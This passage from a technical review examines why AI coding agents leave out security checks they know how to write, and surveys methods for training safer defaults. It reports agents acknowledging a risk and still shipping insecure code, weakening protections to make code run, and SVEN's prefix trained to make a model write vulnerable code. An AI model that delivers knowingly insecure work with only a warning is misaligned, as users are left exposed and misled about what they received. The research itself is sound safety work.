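| Bounds check | Not covered | A few tasks | Best secure pass rate of 53.5% in the C and C++ projects of Shen and colleagues, with a 2025 model |
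| Authenticated endpoint, with authorisation | Exploits for authorisation | Included, in existing projects | Broken access control from all three agents in DryRun's test |

The numbers in the last column support the rough conclusion that models have largely learned to bind ordinary query values but are much less reliable when the correct check depends on the rest of the program. We can't use them to rank the idioms, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what they count.

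Two tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely, among the league's entries at the time, illustrate that dependence. In one, the agent had to restore an address in the home automation program Home Assistant that returned the error log. The old code served the log as a static file, and static files bypassed the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. According to Compagna, the agent read the code for static files and authentication, noticed the bypass, and wrote an ordinary route that required a login. It spent 38 turns reading before its first edit.

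The other task was in Vyper, a compiler for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. When a program reassigned an array using its own elements, as in `a = [a[0], a[1], a[2]]`, the compiled code stored the new length first and then copied the elements. The bounds checks were correctly written, but during the copy they compared each index with the new length, so they could allow an access beyond the array's real contents. After about 90 turns of reading, Fable 5.1 fixed this by copying the elements before storing the length. Haynes points out that the project's functional tests pass with the two steps in either order.

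Home Assistant already had a login system, and the agent only had to make sure the new address used it. Authentication is harder to benchmark in a new program whose description doesn't mention logins. AutoBaxBuilder uses language models to write more scenarios and exploits in the style of BaxBench. It instructs the model that looks for vulnerabilities to ignore authentication flaws if the scenario defines no authentication. This rule makes sense because, without it, a public calculator would count as vulnerable because strangers can use it, and a program that added a login would fail functional tests that don't log in.

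But the rule also prevents AutoBaxBuilder from measuring whether a model adds authentication that nobody requested. If the scenario describes an endpoint that issues refunds but doesn't specify who may call it, a program that lets anyone issue a refund can still get full marks for security. To measure this default, a benchmark would need scenarios in which the program's purpose makes the need for a login obvious, and functional tests that can log in through whatever system the model builds.

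## Why a model omits a protection it knows

When a model leaves the login check off a refund endpoint, it may lack the knowledge to write one, or it may have the knowledge but not apply it. These are Farinha's capability and specification failures. The model may also recognise the need and leave the check out anyway, because another aim wins, such as getting a demo to run. Two simple experiments help to tell these explanations apart:

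| Explanation | If the prompt names the protection | If someone asks the model to review its code |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | It still gets the protection wrong | It misses the flaw |
| The knowledge stays unused | It writes the protection | It finds the flaw |
| Another aim wins | It writes the protection, unless this still conflicts with the other aim | It finds the flaw, and may have mentioned it while writing |

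The reason a model omits a protection it knows can differ from task to task. On SusVibes, even naming the weakness made only a few more of Claude 4 Sonnet's solutions secure. A model can know what a bounds check is and still fail to work out which bound applies.

### Do models recognise the flaw afterwards?

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) used their own company's analyser to find flaws in code from five models of 2024 and 2025, then asked each model to review its own flawed programs, 89 in total. The models reported a vulnerability in 70 (78.7%), which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't use it when writing the code. However, the analyser had flagged every program in the test, so a model that calls all code vulnerable would have scored 100%.

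*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) also tested safe code, by having five small open-weight models assess real Python functions before and after a vulnerability was fixed. In 72% to 97% of cases, a model's written verdict was the same for both versions. Current flagships probably do better, but a high detection rate proves little unless the model is also tested on safe code.

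Blain and Noiseux also repeated 50 tasks with an instruction to follow security best practices and guard against integer overflow. The share of flawed programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%, and barely changed for memory allocation. A typical line was `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves too little memory if the multiplication wraps round. However, the analyser assumed 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, multiplying a positive 32-bit count by four can't wrap, so some of these programs may have been safe where people would actually run them. The missing checks are therefore weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge than they seem.

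*Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) compared 20 models and found that those worse at classifying vulnerabilities also wrote more of them. This also fits the explanation that models omit protections because they lack the knowledge, although weaker models tend to be worse in general. Most of the 20 avoided SQL injection and out-of-bounds reads, but integer overflow was among their most common flaws.

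### Signals inside the model

As a model reads code, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these numbers whether the code is vulnerable. Wiryadi's probes gave the vulnerable function a higher vulnerability score than its fixed version in 61% to 67% of 147 cases, even though their training examples included none of the types of weakness tested. Guessing would give 50%, so the activations held a little information that was missing from the written verdicts.

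Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, examined eight models on C code. They averaged the activations for vulnerable functions (v̄) and for the fixed versions (s̄), and calculated the direction from one average to the other:

d = (v̄ − s̄) / ‖v̄ − s̄‖

For each new pair, they checked whether (v − s) · d > 0, meaning the vulnerable version lies further along this direction than its fix. This was true for 87% to 88% of pairs. But when a probe had to judge functions one at a time, its chance of scoring a random vulnerable function above a random secure one was at best 0.648.

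These results are compatible because two programs usually differ from each other much more than a program differs from its fixed version. In the same way, almost everyone is taller in shoes than barefoot, but you can infer little from a stranger's height about whether they are wearing shoes. A model writing an endpoint has only one version to go on, so it may lack the comparison that makes the danger easy to detect. Fixes also tend to add code, so part of the signal may reflect only the presence of an extra check.

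Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence that it knows the protection it omits. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* describes a method that adds a vector to one layer while the model writes. The vector points from insecure towards secure code. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to write code to save a stock order in a database. It wrote a query with question marks as placeholders for the values when steered towards security, but pasted the values into the SQL when steered the opposite way. Adding one vector can hardly teach a model new syntax, so this model almost certainly knew the parameterised form already.

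*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (Yu, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) used a separate correction for each type of weakness and applied it only when a probe detected a risk. This raised the share of secure code from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9%. All the models in these steering and probing experiments are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for flagship models.

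### A guard that depended on one character

Knowledge can also go unused for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, made tiny random changes to coding requests. One request asked for a function that unpacks an archive into a folder, and DeepSeek-Coder 33B included a check against path traversal. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" in the description, the model left the check out. It could obviously write one, and the typo had no bearing on whether the function needed it. (The original check was itself imperfect, because it compared the paths as plain text.)

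The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, to predict whether the answer would be both functional and secure. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.753 for weaknesses that involve handling untrusted input and 0.674 for those that depend on one local choice, such as an encryption algorithm. Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model settles the overall shape of a function, including any guards, before it starts writing, and makes local choices as it reaches them. SQL injection doesn't fully fit this explanation, because the probes predicted it relatively well (0.780) even though using a placeholder is a small change within one line.

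### Insecure examples in training data

In pretraining, a model learns to continue code as its human authors did, including their mistakes. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) examines a file-serving pattern that is common on GitHub and vulnerable to path traversal. Researchers asked several older chatbots, including GPT-3.5, for code to serve files, and 76 of 80 answers were vulnerable, as were 56 of 80 when the researchers asked for a secure version from the start. Some of these chatbots may not have known the safe form. The experiment can't establish that the GitHub examples caused the flaws, because nobody trained the same chatbots without those examples.

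Xia and Alalfi (2025), in *Taught by the Flawed*, ran that kind of comparison on a very small scale. They scanned 113,811 Python functions with Bandit, a static analyser, which flagged about 6%. They trained one copy of a small model on all the functions and another on only those Bandit hadn't flagged. When both were asked to check whether a user exists in a database, the first model inserted the name into the SQL text and the second used question marks as placeholders. However, the second model's query repeated the same condition many times and needed repair before it could run. Most of the other four prompts produced code too broken to judge, so Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak.

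The 6% figure may also understate the problem. How the model writes queries depends on the share of SQL queries in the collection that contain pasted-in values. That share could be large even if few functions are insecure, because most functions never touch a database.

### Imitating the surrounding code

Insecure examples in the project itself can have a similar effect. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 145 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. In each task, a model had to rewrite a missing piece of code, and the researchers varied which other parts of the project it could see. They ran functional tests and an exploit on every answer.

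When models saw only the file they were editing, the secure pass rate was 12.6%. It rose to 24.8% when the prompt also included the project's relevant safeguards and the path that untrusted input takes through the code. Adding one insecure example from the project's existing code to this fuller prompt raised the share of answers that worked but were exploitable by 6.3 percentage points, even though the correct safeguard was still in the prompt. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points.

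In one case from OpenEMR, a medical records system, the missing code had to check that the user was allowed to amend patient records. This permission appeared only in a different file. Similar pages had no check, and models often copied them. When given generic security advice, models tended to check only for a login, which the attacker had, or to require administrator rights, which locked out an ordinary clinician. When models were shown the right safeguard, 12 of 18 answers were secure. Four others checked the permission only after the program had processed the request.

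Across all 145 tasks, the researchers labelled the answers that worked but were exploitable, sometimes with more than one label. In 44%, the model needed a safeguard from elsewhere in the project, but the prompt didn't include an adequate one. In 16%, the prompt included the safeguard but the model didn't use it, and in 10% the model used it wrongly. In 19%, the answer resembled an insecure example in the prompt. Only 13% lacked a generic defence that needs no knowledge of the project. "Missing knowledge" can therefore mean a missing fact about one project as well as a gap in what the model learned in training.

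Coding agents can look for such facts, but they seldom do. In the same study, 71% of their searches were for functional terms, such as a file format, and 9% were for security concepts. The relevant safeguard came up in only 27% to 36% of their runs, depending on the agent.

*SoK* (2025), by contrast, reports no significant difference in how often six models reproduced flaws when shown vulnerable functions rather than their patched versions. With only 200 functions, the experiment could have missed an effect of six points. Its functions also came from a general collection, whereas Yu, Fan and colleagues used insecure code closely related to the task. Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect in C and C++ projects, also from similar code nearby, so imitation may depend on how relevant the insecure code is to the task.

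### Rewards that count only working code

Reinforcement learning can give a model a reason to leave protections out. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the usual reward for working code:

R = tests passed / total tests.

If the tests for the customer lookup log in first, the versions with and without `login_required` both score 1. If the tests don't log in, the unprotected version still scores 1 but the protected version scores 0, so training makes the model less likely to add the check, even if it can write the check correctly.

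This argument follows from how the training works, but it is uncertain how much the effect matters in practice. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with tests that log in and one with tests that don't, and then compare the endpoints they write.

### Flaws in 200 deployed applications

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* looks for the causes in real software. The researchers searched GitHub for traces left by two tools, Claude Code and Lovable. They kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits and lines of code. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were live on the internet. They audited 200 of the live ones, chosen at random.

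Two AI agents, each run with two different sets of security instructions, produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities. The researchers merged duplicates, another agent discarded cases it couldn't exploit, and two people then reviewed each remaining case. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities and rated about two thirds of them as high or critical. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability.

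| OWASP category | Share of vulnerabilities | Share of applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 28.6% | 64.0% |
| Injection | 16.8% | 54.0% |
| Authentication failures | 14.8% | 51.5% |

The injection figures are weak evidence about SQL injection alone. OWASP's category also covers cross-site scripting, and almost half of the injection flaws were in code for the browser, where SQL injection is unlikely.

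The researchers then read the code, comments and history behind each vulnerability and sorted the causes into eight failure modes in three classes:

| Class | Failure mode | What happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | The agent protected some parts of the program but not others that needed the same protection | 9.3% |
| | Forgotten obligations | The agent postponed a protection and never returned to it | 4.2% |
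| Objective (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | The agent chose an insecure design that was good enough for a demonstration | 14.7% |
| | Function-fix side effects | The agent fixed an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% |
| Knowledge (63.4%) | Hidden security rules | The code broke a rule that the request didn't state | 55.5% |
| | User-dependent security | The agent relied on the user to take a security step | 6.1% |
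| | Hallucination | The protection relied on something that didn't exist, such as an invented library function | 1.1% |
| | Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 0.8% |

One forgotten obligation was in a login route. Translated into Python, it looked roughly like this:

```python
@app.post("/signin")
def sign_in():
    user = find_user(request.form["email"])
    # TODO: check the password once the users table has one
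    login_user(user)
    return redirect("/")
```

In one application, anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user. A comment shows that the agent had the relevant knowledge, but the application went live without the check. In another application, an agent wrote a check for API keys and applied it to a new group of routes, but left 11 older routes open.

The three classes only partly match the three explanations at the start of this section. Objective defects fit the explanation that another aim takes priority. In the memory defects above, the agent had the knowledge but didn't apply it everywhere. The "knowledge" label is less informative, because most of that class consists of hidden security rules. If code puts a visitor's text into a web page without escaping it, we can see that nobody asked for escaping, but we can't tell whether the agent knew it was necessary.

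### Replaying the original requests

The researchers chose 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering every failure mode except hallucination. They restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature again and checked whether the flaw returned. The baseline was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt like one a non-expert might write. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. The researchers tested each vulnerability three times under each configuration, for a total of 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

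| Configuration | Flaw returned, all targets (210 runs) | Flaw returned, hidden security rules (66 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 11.0% | 6.1% |
| Agent has a security skill (a set of reusable instructions) | 11.9% | 9.1% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 24.2% |
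| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.5% | 40.9% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 45.7% | 36.4% |

Asking for "production-ready" code reduced the failures on hidden security rules from 16 runs to 4. The phrase names no weakness and explains no protection, so the model must have known most of those rules already. This is the best evidence that models often don't use what they know. In 22% of the combinations of target and configuration, three identical runs also produced both secure and insecure code.

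Asking the agent to review its changes made little difference, which seems to conflict with the high detection rate Blain and Noiseux measured. One likely reason for the discrepancy is that they asked specifically about security, whereas a general request for a review may lead an agent to check only that the feature works.

Missing knowledge or skill probably explains some failures of the weakest model, Luna, since Terra did much better with the same prompts. But Sol, the strongest, did no better than Terra. In this experiment, adding a four-word requirement such as "ready for production use" would have helped more than switching from Terra to Sol.

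The detailed technical prompt caused the most failures. According to the researchers, it led agents to follow the specification more literally and rely less on their own judgement about security. This fits the idea that another aim takes priority, in this case doing exactly what the user wrote. But the technical details may also have steered agents towards a less secure design. The researchers advise people not to specify details they don't fully understand.

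The agents' own records are the clearest evidence that knowledge isn't enough. In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), the agent acknowledged the risk in writing and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. The study's term for this is "awareness–action gap". Missing knowledge can't explain these runs. Either the agent put another aim first, or it left the decision to the user, who may not have understood the warning. The agent may also have recognised the risk in some of the other 344 runs without writing it down.

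The replay has several limits. Every target was a flaw that an AI agent had already produced once, so 25.7% is not the failure rate on ordinary requests. The sample also contains fewer hidden security rules than the full set of vulnerabilities, but weighting the failure modes by their frequency in the audit makes little difference, giving a baseline rate of about 25% and a production-ready rate of about 8%. Three runs of one target are not independent, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. All the replays used GPT-5.6 models, whereas the original applications came from projects with traces of Claude Code or Lovable, and other models may respond differently to the same prompts. The researchers checked only whether the original flaw came back, so a run without it counted as a success even if it introduced a different flaw or never got the feature working.

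## Training on secure and vulnerable examples

In the replay experiment, the model often left out protections it could write unless the prompt asked for "production-ready" code, so users who don't think to ask may go without them. Model developers can try to make these protections the default through further training, for example by using secure and vulnerable versions of the same code to make the model more likely to generate the secure one. This requires access to the model's weights, so researchers have tested these methods mostly on small open-weight models. The resulting scores are more useful for comparing methods than for judging current flagship models.

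### Pairs from security fixes

When programmers fix a vulnerability in a public project, the project's history records the change as a commit, and anyone can compare the code before and after. A fix for the customer lookup might look like this:

```diff
- db.execute("SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = '%s'" % name)
+ db.execute("SELECT name, email FROM customers WHERE name = ?", (name,))
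```

The rest of the file stays the same.

He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, collected 803 pairs of vulnerable and secure code in Python, C and C++ to train a system called SVEN. They had to inspect the commits by hand because many supposed fixes did not fix a vulnerability. An existing dataset listed one commit as a path traversal fix because its message contained words like "path" and "fix", but the commit only changed a folder's name. When the researchers trained on all 15,207 pairs from the same sources without checking them, the resulting model was worse at both security and ordinary coding.

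About a quarter of the 803 pairs fix SQL injection, and another 30% fix out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes or integer overflows. None of the nine weaknesses covered concerns logins or permissions. He and Vechev included a weakness only if they could find more than 40 usable fixes and test for it automatically, and they left out fixes that make sense in only one project. Access control does not fit these criteria well, because its rules differ between applications.

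He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, automated the search for pairs of vulnerable and fixed code to use in their training method, SafeCoder. They filtered 145 million commits by keywords and size, which left about 150,000. CodeQL could analyse about 25,000 of these and confirmed 1,211 fixes, of which 465 remained after rebalancing and cleaning. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ProSec*, suggest that such pairs are rare because programmers correct most insecure code before committing it, so the mistakes never become public.

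### Why methods train only on the changed tokens

In SafeCoder's pairs of vulnerable and secure code, the changed code makes up about 9% of the tokens. A method that trains on the whole secure version therefore gets most of its training signal from code unrelated to security.

Penalising every token in the vulnerable version also causes a problem, because most of that code is fine. Suppose a token appears in both versions after the same text, and the model gives it probability p. Rewarding the token in the secure version adds −log p to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, and penalising it in the vulnerable version adds −log(1 − p). The sum is smallest at p = 1/2, so training pushes the model towards giving the token a probability of 1/2, even where the code is fine.

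SVEN and SafeCoder avoid this with a mask, a list of values m_t that are 1 for changed tokens and 0 for all others. Each token's loss is multiplied by m_t, so unchanged code doesn't contribute to the total. Some fixes only add characters to a line, for example to wrap a value in an escaping function, so the vulnerable version has no changed characters to mark. SVEN therefore marks changed characters in secure code but whole changed lines in vulnerable code.

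The mask that counted the whole program as changed did worst of those He and Vechev tried. Without masks, SafeCoder's share of secure answers fell from 92.1% to 79.9% on the model StarCoder-1B and from 90.9% to 80.3% on Phi-2. Ordinary coding scores didn't fall, probably because SafeCoder mixes the pairs with a much larger set of ordinary instructions.

### SVEN: one model with two prefixes

SVEN leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains two prefixes, which are short sequences of numbers that influence everything the model writes after them. One prefix encourages secure code, and the other encourages vulnerable code so that researchers can test how far an attacker could degrade the model. Each prefix adds only about 0.1% to the model's size.

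Let c be the label of a training program (secure or vulnerable) and ¬c the opposite label. P_c(x_t) is the probability that the model with prefix c gives to the program's token x_t after the preceding text, and P is the original model's prediction. The loss has three parts:

```
L_LM = −Σ m_t · log P_c(x_t)
L_CT = −Σ m_t · log[ P_c(x_t) / (P_c(x_t) + P_¬c(x_t)) ]
L_KL =  Σ (1 − m_t) · KL(P_c ‖ P)

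L = L_LM + w_CT · L_CT + w_KL · L_KL
```

L_LM makes the changed tokens more likely under the matching prefix, and L_CT makes them more likely under that prefix than under the opposite one. L_KL keeps the model's predictions for the unchanged code close to the original model's, using the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The weights w_CT and w_KL balance the three terms. If w_CT is too high, less of the model's code works, and if w_KL is too high, the model keeps writing insecure code.

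On 18 short tasks, the secure prefix raised the share of secure answers from CodeGen-2.7B, an early code model, from 59.1% to 92.3%, as judged by CodeQL. One task was to return an item from a three-element array. The original model often wrote `if (i < 3)`, which accepts negative indices. With the prefix, it almost always checked `i >= 0` as well. The prefix also lowered the model's functional pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from 14.0% to 11.7%.

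The prefix also helped with some weaknesses that were not in the training pairs. The share of secure answers rose from 53.4% to 77.1% on one set of four weaknesses and from 49.1% to 57.3% on another set of 13.

### SafeCoder: a worked example

SafeCoder changes the model itself, during the stage in which the model learns to follow instructions. For each pair, GPT-4 wrote an instruction that describes what the code does and leaves out its security features. The training therefore targets a secure default directly. With o for the tokens of an answer and i for the instruction, the two losses are:

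```
L_sec = −Σ m_t · log P(o_t | o_<t, i)          (secure version)
L_vul = −Σ m_t · log(1 − P(o_t | o_<t, i))     (vulnerable version)
```

L_sec, the likelihood term, rewards the changed tokens in the secure version. L_vul, the unlikelihood term, penalises those in the vulnerable version.

In the customer lookup, the two versions are identical up to `WHERE name =`. The secure version continues with `?` and the vulnerable one with `'`, the quotation mark before `%s`. Suppose the model gives `?` a probability of 0.30, `'` a probability of 0.60 and all other tokens a combined 0.10. The likelihood term is −log 0.30 ≈ 1.20, and the unlikelihood term is −log(1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.92.

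A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, where each probability is proportional to e raised to the logit. Differentiating the two terms shows which way each logit should move. The logit of `'` should fall by 1.20 times the step size, the logit of `?` should rise by 1.15 times and the rest should rise by 0.05 times. One step of size 1 gives these probabilities:

| Next token | Before | After a step with the likelihood term only | After a step with both terms |
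|---|---|---|---|
| `?` | 0.300 | 0.590 | 0.768 |
| `'` | 0.600 | 0.322 | 0.147 |
| Anything else | 0.100 | 0.088 | 0.085 |

The likelihood term alone lowers the quotation mark's probability, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but the unlikelihood term lowers it much faster. Real training takes many small steps and adjusts the weights instead of the logits. Since the model uses the same weights for every query, the preference can carry over to queries outside the training data.

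He et al. tested SafeCoder on six models with up to 7 billion parameters. After ordinary instruction training, 59% to 70% of the models' answers were secure, compared with 89% to 93% with SafeCoder. Removing the unlikelihood term lowered the rate by 5 points on StarCoder-1B and 12 on Phi-2. HumanEval scores fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points across the six models, although the researchers describe the improvement as "security-for-free".

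SafeCoder did little for weaknesses outside its training data. Of the four models tested, only Mistral-7B clearly improved on these (from 57.7% to 67.4%), and StarCoder-1B got worse. SafeCoder seems to have trained most models to make particular repairs rather than to avoid vulnerabilities in general.

### ProSec: preferences between the model's own answers

ProSec creates its own examples instead of searching for commits. Claude 3.5 Haiku lists situations where a given weakness could arise and turns them into ordinary coding requests. The model in training answers these requests, and a static analyser flags the vulnerable answers. The same model then tries to repair its vulnerable code, this time with the weakness named in the prompt, and the analyser checks the result. Xu and colleagues found that models could often fix their own mistakes this way, which suggests that they had already learned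 how to write the secure version.

These pairs then go into preference training, in which a model learns from two answers to the same request, one marked as better. ProSec uses a loss called SimPO:

```
L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ )
```

Here x is the request, y_w the better (secure) answer, y_l the worse (vulnerable) one and |y| an answer's length in tokens. π is the probability the model gives to a whole answer, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and γ are constants. The loss shrinks as the secure answer's average log-probability rises relative to the vulnerable one's. ProSec doesn't use a mask. It may have less need for one, because the tokens that two answers share before they first differ count toward both averages and largely cancel.

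Training on these pairs alone can teach a model to add safeguards everywhere. If a function called `sanitize` appears only in the better answers, the model may start using it in programs that merely print text to a terminal, where it can corrupt the output. ProSec therefore adds pairs with ordinary requests, in which the ordinary answer is better than the security-hardened code.

The proportion of these ordinary pairs strongly affects both security and coding performance. When ProSec kept 10% of them, the analyser flagged 5.9% of the model's code, and the model scored 15.3% on ordinary coding tasks. With 70% of the pairs, the analyser flagged 25.6% and the coding score was 45.1%.

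In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini and CodeLlama-7B on ProSec's examples and, for comparison, on SafeCoder's:

| Model | Vulnerable code, original | SafeCoder's examples | ProSec's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 50.6% | 44.7% | 33.5% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 52.0% | 40.3% | 26.0% |

Average scores on ordinary coding rose slightly for both models. ProSec has far more examples than SafeCoder, but a random subset of the same size as SafeCoder's dataset still worked better. The advantage varied by language. CodeLlama-7B wrote vulnerable code about 20% of the time in Python with either set of examples, but in C it did so 56.9% of the time with SafeCoder's and 32.5% with ProSec's.

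The study uses static analysis both to choose the training pairs and to score the results, so part of the improvement may come from the model learning what such tools don't flag.

### DeepGuard: signals from several layers

The methods described so far train a model through the predictions of its last layer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEEPGUARD* that this leaves out useful information. They trained probes on every layer of five code models. In four of the models, the signal that separates vulnerable from secure code was strongest in a layer before the last.

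DeepGuard combines the activations of the last four layers and passes them to a small classifier, which gives each token a security score. If s_sec and s_vul are the average scores for the two versions in a pair, training reduces

max(0, Δ − (s_sec − s_vul)),

which reaches zero once the secure version scores higher by at least the margin Δ. Two further terms train the model to write the secure version and keep its predictions close to the original model's. Oddly, the last four layers don't include the strongest one in four of the five models. Even so, using four layers gave Seed-Coder-8B a secure pass rate of 80.7%, compared with 73.8% for the last layer alone.

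DeepGuard also steers the model during generation. In training, it builds a table of token values, raising a token's value when the token appears in secure examples and lowering it when the token appears in vulnerable ones. The classifier then rates each incoming prompt, and DeepGuard adds each token's value to its logit, giving the values more weight if the prompt looks risky.

Huang and colleagues trained on SVEN's 803 pairs and tested on 18 short tasks, with unit tests for function and CodeQL for security. They also compared DeepGuard with CodeGuard+, which doesn't retrain the model but constrains what it can write. These are the secure pass rates:

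| Model | Original | SVEN | SafeCoder | CodeGuard+ | DeepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 69.6% | 70.5% | 52.7% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.9% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.0% | 61.0% | 52.2% | 76.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 68.8% | 68.1% | 58.1% | 75.8% | 70.4% |
| Seed-Coder-8B | 61.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 63.8% | 80.7% |

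The paper's headline gain over SVEN is 11.9% in relative terms, or about 8 percentage points. CodeGuard+ beat DeepGuard on both DeepSeek models. SafeCoder made three of the five models worse because much of their code stopped working. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's functional pass rate fell from 91.0% to 63.9%.

DeepGuard's security gain also depends heavily on the steering. When Huang and colleagues switched the steering off on Seed-Coder-8B, the secure pass rate fell to 61.5%, about the same as the original model's, so training alone had not made this model write secure code by default.

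Steering can also make ordinary code worse. With steering on, the HumanEval score fell from 77.4% to 72.1% on Seed-Coder-8B and from 34.8% to 24.5% on DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, though it rose from 52.4% to 56.0% on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. One likely reason is that a penalty applies to a token wherever it occurs. In one example, DeepGuard prevented a command injection by discouraging the `f` that begins a formatted string in Python, but most formatted strings are harmless.

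The researchers also tested four weaknesses that were missing from the training pairs. DeepGuard's working answers stayed mostly secure, while SVEN did noticeably worse on some models. One of the four, buffer overflow, is closely related to the out-of-bounds errors in the training data, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

### SecPI: training a model to think about security first

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, so training can target the thinking as well as the code. For *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search a general collection of coding problems for tasks where the code could introduce security flaws, and kept 1,327. They then gave DeepSeek R1 each task with detailed instructions to list the weaknesses that might apply, draft working code, and check and revise the draft against the list.

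The researchers removed this prompt before training. They trained the target model on the bare task, followed by R1's reasoning and solution, so it learned to consider security without being prompted to. The whole process cost less than $100 for a model with 32 billion parameters.

Wang and colleagues trained four open-weight reasoning models and attacked the resulting code with real exploits. The first two columns of results are secure pass rates, and LiveCodeBench measures ordinary programming ability:

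| Model | CWEval, before → after | BaxBench, before → after | LiveCodeBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% → 62.2% | 18.4% → 22.0% | 59.4% → 52.6% |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9% → 54.1% | 15.7% → 17.3% | 53.2% → 55.3% |
| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6% → 37.1% | 7.3% → 9.3% | 52.0% → 45.0% |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8% → 49.2% | 8.1% → 10.1% | 53.8% → 55.3% |

For BaxBench, both figures come from models first trained on the benchmark's unusual format. The researchers also tested PurpCode, a model trained with reinforcement learning, as another baseline. It had a secure pass rate of 30.9% on CWEval, but it started from a model without built-in reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

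The secure pass rate rose every time, but the models produced working code less often. On CWEval, the share of QwQ's working answers that were secure rose from 57.5% to 87.5%. Dividing QwQ's secure pass rates by these shares implies that its functional pass rate fell from about 84% to 71%. The same calculation gives a smaller drop for each of the other three models.

QwQ also did nearly as well on CWEval without training when given the detailed prompt. Its secure pass rate was 60.7%, and its LiveCodeBench score didn't fall. Training had a clearer advantage on BaxBench, where the prompt didn't change QwQ's secure pass rate. Training also works for users who don't know about the prompt.

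Several variations suggest that SecPI mainly teaches a habit:

- When QwQ learned from its own reasoning instead of R1's, its secure pass rate on CWEval still rose by 8.6 points. It had no stronger teacher to learn new facts from, so it must have made better use of what it knew.
- Training on practical problems that the filter had judged irrelevant to security still raised the rate by 7.6 points. Competition problems lowered it by 2.3.
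- Telling R1 in advance which weaknesses applied made its reasoning less useful for training. R1 treated the weaknesses as given, so the target model didn't learn to look for them.

The gains carried over to languages and weaknesses outside the training data, as expected if the training had taught a general habit rather than a list of repairs. All the training code was in Python, but the secure pass rate also rose by 4.5 to 14.0 points on CWEval's tasks in other languages. When the researchers trained QwQ only on injection weaknesses, it improved on memory safety, and the reverse also held. The paper's abstract reports a 9.9% gain from injection to memory safety, but the size of this gain is uncertain because the detailed results give a different figure and appear to have two rows swapped.

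Wang and colleagues don't report separate results for access control. The habit would probably produce more login checks, but not necessarily the right permissions.

### How well hardened models hold up

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, an audit from January 2026, tests SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, which rewrites the prompt instead of training the model. The auditors reworded the comments in each task and measured security again. Turning the comments into informal, beginner-style questions lowered the share of secure answers by about 9 points for SVEN and 3 for SafeCoder. Reversing the security advice, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation", lowered it by 13 points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. The informal questions are the fairer test of a default, since a model that obeys the reversed comment is following instructions.

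He and Vechev had also tried rewording, and SVEN stayed at 100%. But they varied only one task, an SQL query of a kind that appeared often in SVEN's training data.

The auditors also ran the code and found that SVEN and SafeCoder, like PromSec, had high CodeQL ratings that hid broken programs. CodeQL overstated the share of secure, working code by a factor of about 11 for SVEN and 22 for SafeCoder, and 46% of SVEN's outputs and 37% of SafeCoder's didn't work. The auditors didn't run the same tests on the original models, so we can't tell how many of these failures the hardening caused. The models tested, such as CodeLlama-7B and GPT-3.5, were also old and weak.

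The evaluations of later methods address part of this criticism. DeepGuard's requires working code but still relies on CodeQL to assess security. SecPI's uses functional tests and real exploits, which addresses the auditors' main objection to the scoring. But the main experiments for both use standard prompts, so they don't show whether the gains hold when prompts are casually reworded.

### Effects outside code

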